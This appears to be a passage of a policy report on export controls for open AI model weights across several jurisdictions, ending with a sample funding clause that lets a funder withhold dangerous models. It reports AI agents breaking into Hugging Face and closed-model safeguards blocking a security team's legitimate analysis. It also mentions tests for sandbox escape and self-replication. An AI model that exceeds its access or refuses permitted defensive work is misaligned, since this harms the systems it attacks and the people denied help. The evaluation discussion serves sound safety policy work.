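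The EU exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning that someone has already made them available without restricting their further distribution. The Dutch government required a licence for Ron Fouchier's bird-flu paper because it reasoned that an unprinted manuscript was not yet public. On that reading, if the EU listed weights, each developer would need a licence for the first upload, and the exemption would protect only the people who copied the file later. A developer could reply that the exemption exists to protect open science and does little for it if it doesn't cover publishing. The Dutch reading fits the wording better, but the Dutch courts left the point unsettled.

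The EU also exempts basic scientific research, meaning work that mainly aims to produce new knowledge rather than serve a practical purpose. National models would have trouble qualifying, for the same reason they rarely fit the AI Act's research exemption.

Two other provisions allow governments to act on unlisted items. Under Article 4, a national authority can tell an exporter that an item needs a licence because a buyer may intend it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This works better for a shipment to a known customer than for an upload with no particular recipient. Article 9 is more useful because it lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. Italy could in principle use it to stop Domyn from publishing a dangerous version of EUROPA, without changing the terms of the Frontier challenge. But companies can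 usually move model weights freely within the EU, so a partner in Germany with a copy could still upload it unless the German government also acted.

Switzerland has its own goods control law, but its control list comes from the same international agreements, mainly the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their controls. The Swiss exemption for public information is also the same in substance, so the Apertus team needs no export licence today. The Federal Council could change that by amending an ordinance, without a vote in Parliament.

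### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's announcement lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

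The restrictions cover the "core technology" of frontier models, which means weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model is subject to them if it meets any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, used Epoch AI's estimates to work out which Chinese models had met each threshold by 20 October.

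| Threshold | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|
| At least 2 trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | None; the largest are at about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Among the global top ten in a public ranking | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The compute threshold matches the US threshold in 4E091 and is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Chinese developers have too little computing power to reach it soon. They often build mixture-of-experts models, so they would reach a limit on the total number of weights earlier. However, developers can easily avoid a weight limit, for example by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

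The top-ten threshold is the vaguest and could apply most widely. A model can qualify through its overall performance, one specialised skill, how often people call it, its safety or the efficiency of its training. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the threshold applies to a model's rank at the time of export. A small but popular model might therefore need a licence. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the example of DeepInfer, a system for running models faster that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. It supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on the OpenRouter platform, so it could count as core technology of a top-ten model.

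According to Akin, the technologies that would need a licence under this draft include translation between Chinese and China's minority languages above certain levels of performance. National language models elsewhere have a similar purpose. A Swiss university can publish a model for Romansh without permission, but a Chinese university with an equally good model for Tibetan or Uyghur might need a licence.

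The bans cover systems that use AI to write malicious code, or alter it to escape detection, if they perform well enough to attack critical infrastructure, military or central government systems. According to Colville, the draft's tests include breaking out of a closed test environment and self-replication. The other bans cover high-performance agents for those settings, models trained on what China classes as "core data", and very accurate systems for verifying whether media in cross-border data is synthetic. Using AI to find security flaws is restricted, not banned. A general model that writes attacks well, as GLM-5.3 did against Firefox, could be banned, restricted or neither, depending on how it scores on the draft's tests.

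### Licences to publish

Like the American rule, the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Akin reads this exemption as covering every AI entry, including the bans, so it would cover the versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen that people have already downloaded. But the draft treats a new release as an export, so a Chinese developer would need a licence before uploading a restricted model. Under 4E091, an American developer could take such a model outside the controls by uploading it.

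The ministry proposes to make that licence easy to get. According to the official answers that accompanied the announcement (reproduced in part in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*), open-sourcing AI technology qualifies for "automatic" licences and other simplified measures. The ministry describes the result as 即报即出, which roughly means that a company can export as soon as it reports the export. These measures apply only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use them to publish a banned one.

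Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic the licences will be. Colville found no existing procedure for technology exports, and the nearest precedent, a procedure for importing goods, usually takes ten working days. A two-week delay would hardly hurt a company that plans its releases months ahead. Such a procedure also gives officials a new opportunity to hold back a release.

The two ministries began collecting information before the rules were final. Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register any transfer of a listed technology, including transfers already under way. The duty applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case the ministry names. A worldwide licence such as Apache 2.0 probably counts as licensing abroad. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form also includes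 a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

On 22 October, six days after the new registration duty began, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家. A state outlet has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, so the report is better evidence of what Beijing wants companies to expect than of how officials will handle registration of a model they dislike.

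The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have issued final rules by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, though the firm may have written it some weeks earlier. Until the ministries adopt the final catalogue, companies have to register but don't need the new licences.

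### Whether China has turned against open models

In July 2026 Chinese leaders were both praising open release and discussing limits on it. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping urging a conference in Shanghai on 17 July to "encourage open-source" and calling in the same speech for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. On 8 July, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. On 21 July People's Daily Online carried an article that welcomed Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, as a new step for Chinese AI. Three months later, the ministries set a threshold of 2 trillion weights.

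Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the options in those talks as ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much milder than the harshest of these. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), calls the draft a sign of a "potential shift" in Beijing's long embrace of open models. Colville thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, and that the power to delay or block them later matters more than the paperwork. The draft's text is compatible with both readings. A refused or delayed licence for a popular open model would distinguish between them, but there hasn't been one yet.

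The draft is weak evidence about whether a state would abandon its own openness rule. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are private companies that chose to publish their weights, and no known funding condition required them to. Beijing has not broken a promise to taxpayers or excused a laboratory from a contract, and its state-owned companies have not stopped publishing. In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that China Telecom had put the weights of a new model on Hugging Face. That model has 285 billion weights, far below the 2-trillion threshold, so the release is little evidence of what the state would do with its strongest models.

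The draft shows how quickly a government that praises open models can acquire the power to stop them, even without owning or funding any, and that its motive need not be danger. China's catalogue has long listed technologies in which the country leads, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the addition of battery manufacturing in July 2025 as a sign of confidence in that lead. ChinaTalk places the frontier-model entry among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property. A harmless model could need a licence if it ranked in the global top ten for training efficiency, while a dangerous model outside every ranking might not. The entries on malicious code would be a better template for an export rule aimed at hazardous capability.

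### The United States in 2026

American policy has favoured open weights since the rescission, partly because officials would rather see foreigners build on American models than on Chinese ones. Companies made the case for open weights in a July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet and is part of US military systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and give up leadership in open models to other countries.

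In August the White House decided not to test Chinese open-weight models under its new framework. Testing could have helped hospitals and companies learn what they were installing, though it could not have kept the weights from Americans, who could already download them. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows that the government has the skill to run such tests.

Washington has been stricter about closed models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a headline in a trade digest from Shenzhen's city government. By early July it had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's main models, according to a later issue. The owners of these models keep the weights, and the same order could not have cut off access to a model that foreigners had already downloaded.

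If the Commerce Department tried to require a licence to publish weights, developers would probably sue on free-speech grounds, relying on the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts almost never allow. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

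The analogy's weak point is that judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, while nobody reads weights. Defenders can answer that researchers study weights closely, and that publishing a model communicates a scientific result as much as publishing a table of measurements does. A court might accept this and still uphold a narrow rule. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. A licence requirement for every model above 10²⁶ operations would be hard to defend on that basis. A requirement limited to models that had failed a test for biological weapons risk, with a short deadline and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend.

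### What each regime means for a national model

No current national model outside China appears to need an export licence. The table shows how that could change under each regime if a project in a smaller state built a hazardous model and the regime applied to it.

| Regime | Publishing the hazardous model | Sharing it privately abroad |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of 2025, if revived | Free | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations |
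| EU law | Free unless a government adds a control; then probably a licence | The same |
| Swiss law | Free unless the government changes its list; then probably a licence | The same |
| China's draft, if another state copied it | Automatic licence if restricted, forbidden if banned | Ordinary licence if restricted, forbidden if banned |

The American rule of 2025 could have reached some foreign projects because it covered certain weights that foreign developers produced on advanced chips made with American technology. Switzerland, Poland and Portugal were not among the 18 favoured allies. If Apertus had been sixteen times larger, its team might have needed American permission to send an unfinished version to a partner abroad, but not to publish the finished one. A project like Latam-GPT, with contributors in many countries, would have been most exposed during training, when partners exchange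 unpublished files.

Under European and Swiss law, if a worrying test result arrived two weeks before a release, a government could still impose an emergency national control on every holder of the weights in its country. Nobody has used the law this way for a model. Officials would have little time to draft the control, justify it on public-security grounds and notify the Commission.

The Chinese draft affects most smaller states more through the models they use than through the ones they publish. A Thai ministry could still use a restricted Qwen model through an API, since China's commerce ministry leaves API access, apps and light on-device versions outside the controls. To run the full model on its own servers, the Thai ministry would need the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that giving weights to a foreign customer counts as an export even if the Chinese company keeps all its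 rights in them, and private deliveries are not among the cases that the commerce ministry has promised to simplify. If Alibaba published the same model openly, the model would qualify for an automatic licence, and the Thai ministry could download it without a licence of its own.

The draft would make it easier for foreign governments to get Chinese weights through open release than through a private sale, but Beijing would decide model by model whether to allow that release. A project that depends on Qwen can protect itself by keeping its own copy of each version, with its licence and publication date, because the exemption covers what is already public.

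## Writing a release condition with an exception for dangerous models

A funder can write an exception for dangerous models into the release condition before training starts. This is simpler than an emergency export control, which takes time to draft and binds everyone in a country, including people who never took public money. Supporters of open models disagree about whether funders should include such an exception.

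### The case for releasing without exceptions

More than 200 organisations signed the July 2026 letter that Microsoft published on American policy towards open weights. They argue that people who hold a model's weights control their own data and do not depend on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need comparably capable models because attackers already use advanced AI, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company's staff would miss. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

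The best evidence for the point about defenders comes from the same month, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the security team's requests for help analysing the attack. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers.

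European advocates also worry about secrecy. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, calls "secret is safer" a recurring mistake that lets companies hide their errors. Her recent example is Britain's National Health Service, which made its code repositories private by default after an Anthropic model proved good at finding software flaws. Days later, the government's digital service advised public bodies to keep their code open by default. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, says the leaders of closed laboratories have been calling their more open competitors inherently risky. An exception for dangerous models could give such companies, or a funded developer that wants to join them, a respectable reason to keep a valuable product private.

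These arguments do not quite justify making release a condition of funding. The letter defends the freedom to publish, whereas an unconditional rule would require publication. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the letter while keeping their strongest models closed, and OpenAI had delayed its open model for safety tests. The Hugging Face team needed only one good open model, and it had GLM-5.2. Withholding a single new model would not have changed that, although the team might not have had GLM-5.2 if every developer had applied a strict rule for withholding models. The health service's case is about code, which its owner can still patch, so it is a poor guide to weights.

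### The case for a conditional rule

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission to the EU, asks for tiered release standards. Developers of weak models would face few restrictions, and developers of stronger ones would have to give progressively better evidence that they can control the risks. Özcan and colleagues, from the same think tank, would let only vetted researchers download models above the threshold, or let researchers use them in a closed environment without receiving the weights. They would withhold any model that cannot be released safely.

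Their first reason is that developers have no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Their second is that a narrow exception now protects open release later. Nuclear accidents changed public opinion and regulation for decades, and the Centre for Future Generations expects that one serious misuse of an open model could bring restrictions on all of them. The centre does not want governments to favour closed models in general, and it suggests that public computing centres give preference to applicants who propose open-source approaches.

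The scheme's weakness is that neither document sets a threshold. Both leave that to the AI safety institutes, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities. If a funder wrote "demonstrated safety" into a grant agreement today, the project would not know exactly what it had to demonstrate, and a cautious official could always ask for another test. Özcan and colleagues also accept that strict thresholds might keep most of the world from ever using some models.

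A tiered standard would work best if every developer had to follow it, but a funder can bind only the project it pays for. If EUROPA had to withhold a model because it was as good at hacking as Kimi K3, anyone planning an attack would download Kimi K3 instead. This suggests a narrower rule for public funding than the one the centre wants for the whole industry. The funder should presume release, and anyone who wants to withhold a model should have to show that it is dangerous and that publishing it would add to the danger.

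### Five designs in three cases

Funders can write the condition in at least five ways. The table shows how each applies to a harmless model less capable than the best open-weight models, a model as capable as they are, and a model that would be the first open-weight model with some hazardous capability.

| Design | Trailing model | Level model | First open model with a hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
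| Unconditional release | The public gets it on time | The public gets it, at little added risk | The developer must publish it or break the agreement |
| Waiver by the funder | The public gets it unless an official is nervous | The outcome depends on the official | Works if someone with authority understands the test result in time |
| Capability trigger | The public gets it after a short check | A relative trigger allows release; an absolute one may forbid it | The developer withholds it, if the tests reveal the capability |
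| Delayed or staged release | An old model arrives even later | The public waits some months for little gain in safety | Defenders gain time, and then everyone gets the model |
| Hosted access in place of weights | The public loses most of what it paid for | The public loses the weights, and misusers download another model | Gives the strongest protection |

Unconditional release is the best design for nearly every national model that exists today, but it is the worst for the rare dangerous model, where the choice matters most. Adding a waiver would not easily fix this, because an official would have to use it under pressure, without a procedure, and possibly against the wishes of a minister who had already announced the model.

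Delay works better for some dangers than others. If a model finds flaws in common software, its developer can warn the makers, who may repair many of them within three months. Nobody can issue a comparable repair for advice on growing a virus. Delay also makes harmless models more outdated. A model that trailed the best open weights by 21 months at the end of training would trail by about 24 after a three-month hold. The Manhattan Institute proposes a more useful form of delay for American companies. They would publish open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, but only after the models had passed independent risk evaluations. In return, they could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. The institute thinks that developers favour Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

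Hosted access is a poor general rule because offices that handle confidential documents in-house, as Ticino's translators do, need the weights. But if a model exceeds the danger threshold, hosted access is the best substitute.

A good clause can therefore combine the designs by making release the default, allowing a short delay for testing, using a trigger to identify exceptions, and requiring hosted access while an exception lasts.

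### A sample clause for a project like EUROPA

The draft below is for a competition like the one EUROPA won, whose public announcements mentioned no exception. All the numbers are suggestions.

1. Duty. The Consortium shall publish the Model's weights, architecture and running code under the Apache 2.0 licence within 90 days of the end of training (the Release Date). Nobody may publish the weights before the Evaluator has completed the check in paragraph 2.
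2. Short check. Within 14 days of the end of training, the Evaluator shall compare the Model with the Reference Models in three Risk Areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and action beyond human control. If the Model does not exceed them in any area, the Consortium shall publish it at once. The Reference Models are the strongest models in each area that anyone can download on the day the check begins, leaving out the Consortium's own.
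3. Full test. Otherwise the Evaluator has 45 more days. It shall remove the Model's refusals, train it to perform as well as possible in the Risk Area, give it suitable tools, and treat the Reference Models in the same way.
4. Trigger. The exception applies if the Evaluator finds that the Model gives serious help in a Risk Area, as Annex 1 describes it, and that the Model either gives clearly more help than every Reference Model or gives the same help at less than a tenth of the cost.
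5. Decision. If the Evaluator makes that finding, the Panel shall decide within 14 days whether to withhold the weights, for up to three months at a time. The Consortium may not publish them while the Panel is deciding. If the Evaluator has made no finding by the Release Date, the Consortium shall publish, unless the Panel grants a single extension of 30 days.
6. Substitutes. While the Panel withholds the weights, the Consortium shall offer hosted access at cost and on equal terms, publish a weaker version that passes the test, and publish its methods except for details that would themselves give serious help in a Risk Area. It may not supply the weights to any customer. It shall leave a copy with the computing centre, and the Funder may publish that copy once the Panel permits release.
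7. Reasons. Within ten days of a decision to withhold, the Panel shall publish the Risk Area, the names of the Evaluator and the Reference Models, a general account of the difference between them, and the votes, with any dissent.
8. Review. The Panel shall repeat the comparison every three months. The Consortium shall publish the weights at the end of each period unless the Panel votes to renew the restriction. After a year, renewal requires four of its five votes.
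9. Protection. The Funder may not reduce a payment or a later score because the Consortium complied with this clause.

**The trigger** has an absolute part and a relative part. The relative part keeps the Consortium from having to close a model no more dangerous than those already on Hugging Face. The absolute part keeps it from having to close a harmless model that is slightly better than others at a harmless task. For example, a new model that could attack Firefox as GLM-5.3 did would not trigger the exception at a similar price, but would at less than a tenth of the price.

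Because the exception compares a model's danger with that of models already published, it ends whenever another company publishes an equally dangerous model. That is uncomfortable, but by then withholding the public model would protect nobody. A project might also raise the limit itself by publishing a series of versions, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Leaving the Consortium's own models out of the comparison prevents this.

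Annex 1 should describe abilities in words, for example "finds and exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software without help from an expert". The Evaluator can then choose current tests for that ability.

**The Evaluator** should be under contract before training starts, and the Funder should pay it. For a European project, it could be a national safety institute or one of the outside evaluators that the EU's AI Office has been bringing together. Özcan and colleagues recommend the "safety case" that the UK's AI Security Institute uses, a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to evidence. Testing also needs computing time, and reserving 2 per cent of EUROPA's one-year allocation would provide about a week. If the Evaluator works on the computing centre's own machines, the weights can stay at the centre.

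The Panel makes the decision because the other candidates all have an interest in it. Domyn sells AI products, the Commission chose Domyn, and an evaluator may worry mainly about the danger it has just measured. Before training starts, the Funder could appoint five people, including at least one who builds on open models and can explain what would be lost if the weights were withheld. None of them should work for the Consortium or the department that runs the competition.

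The steps take at most 14 + 45 + 14 = 73 days, which leaves 17 days before the Release Date. If the Evaluator is late and has found no danger, the weights are released anyway, so officials cannot keep a model closed by failing to act. If the Evaluator finds a danger, the weights stay private until the Panel decides.

**Published reasons** should let an outsider judge whether the Panel applied the trigger, but not explain how to repeat the dangerous result. Naming the Risk Area reveals that a model of this size can do the task, though a competent rival could probably have guessed that.

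**The review** happens every three months because another open model might catch up with EUROPA within months. A yearly review could then keep the weights private long after the reason for withholding them had gone.

The Commission would have to put such a clause in the next call, because adding it to EUROPA's agreement now would change the terms on which others competed. For EUROPA, a binding commitment to the AI Office could serve part of the same purpose.

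### What hosted access can replace

In its 2023 competition, the Commission accepted research findings as a substitute for open release. Findings are of some use to scientists, but not to a hospital or a small company. Hosted access gives them a working model, and Apertus, a public model, has already reached users this way.

According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), the organisation offered Apertus to anyone outside Switzerland from the day of its release, while Swisscom served people inside the country. For the first month, Public AI set aside over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, equivalent to about 160 GPUs running continuously. A year at that rate would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours, roughly a seventh of what the Swiss computing centre contributed to training, though the GPUs may not be comparable. A funder that wants hosted access as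 a fallback therefore needs to budget for it from the start.

Public AI offered this service alongside the weights, so it did not matter that 20 clusters held copies. If the weights had to stay private, they could leak from any of those clusters. Amazon Web Services was also a lead partner, and a state that wants independence from American suppliers might not accept that arrangement for its only copy. A closed model would need a few well-guarded public sites, which would be slower and more expensive for users far away.

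A hosted model also has to attract users. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, describe publicly funded models that people do not use, and partly blame national laboratories' lack of product skills. They propose a shared public company with one programming interface, and each country would run and adapt the models in its own data centres. If a model's weights are withheld, such a company could offer access to it more reliably than a university team that had never planned to run a service.

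For researchers, Özcan and colleagues suggest closed environments modelled on existing university systems. A biologist could test the model there and study how it answers. If the operator also allowed fine-tuning, it would have to check what users were training the model to do. Security teams like Hugging Face's need a different exception, because ordinary filters interfere with their work. The operator could check who they are and give them accounts with fewer restrictions. An office with secret documents would still need a private copy, and for that it would have to use the weaker published version or another open model.

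### How such clauses fail

A clause can look complete but depend on a test that nobody can run. The early signs are an agreement that refers to "appropriate evaluation" without naming an evaluator, and a budget with no money or computing time for one. Later, the evaluation report may contain only refusal rates and scores on written questions, because the testers lacked the staff and time to try to make the model as dangerous as possible. Publishing by default then reduces safety, because unskilled testers will rarely find dangerous capabilities. A funder that cannot find a competent evaluator should postpone the call for a very large model or ask for a smaller one.

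An outdated trigger is easy to recognise once models move past it. If a clause named a benchmark and a score, every ordinary model might exceed that score two years later. An index can also change while keeping its name. A limit of 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index would have applied to GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but not in November. Another sign of an outdated trigger is a list of comparison models fixed when the grant began.

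The decision can also come after the upload, as it did in the Korean contest. An auditor can check for this by comparing the upload date with the date of the test report. The risk is greatest when many people can publish from the project's account, or when the team plans to post early versions during training. A clause that covers only the final model would miss an early snapshot that is nearly as capable, so the funder should define "Model" to include snapshots.

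A developer that withholds its model's weights for profit will usually want to keep selling the model. It may ask for the exception shortly before launching a paid product, refuse to let outsiders repeat its tests, or offer the "dangerous" weights privately to large customers. The sample clause removes most of the financial reward by requiring hosted access at cost and forbidding private supply. A company could still profit from consultancy on a model that only it could run, which is another reason to keep the decision with the Panel.

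A developer may also be sold. Tan and colleagues cite Silo AI, a Finnish company that used public supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Baker would require publicly funded projects to keep serving the public through any sale. The sample clause meets this requirement for the weights because the computing centre holds a copy, which a new owner could not stop the Funder from publishing later.

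The funder's wish to publish may be the hardest problem for the drafter to solve. On the day the Commission chose EUROPA, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the project would show "that we can match the best while staying true to our values" (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Her portfolio covers technological sovereignty and security, so she could have to choose between them. A funder under this pressure might announce a launch event before testing begins, replace a Panel member, question the Evaluator's methods only after a bad result, or rewrite Annex 1 during the last month. The funder can guard against the first and last of these by announcing no launch date until the Evaluator has reported and by freezing the annex when training ends.
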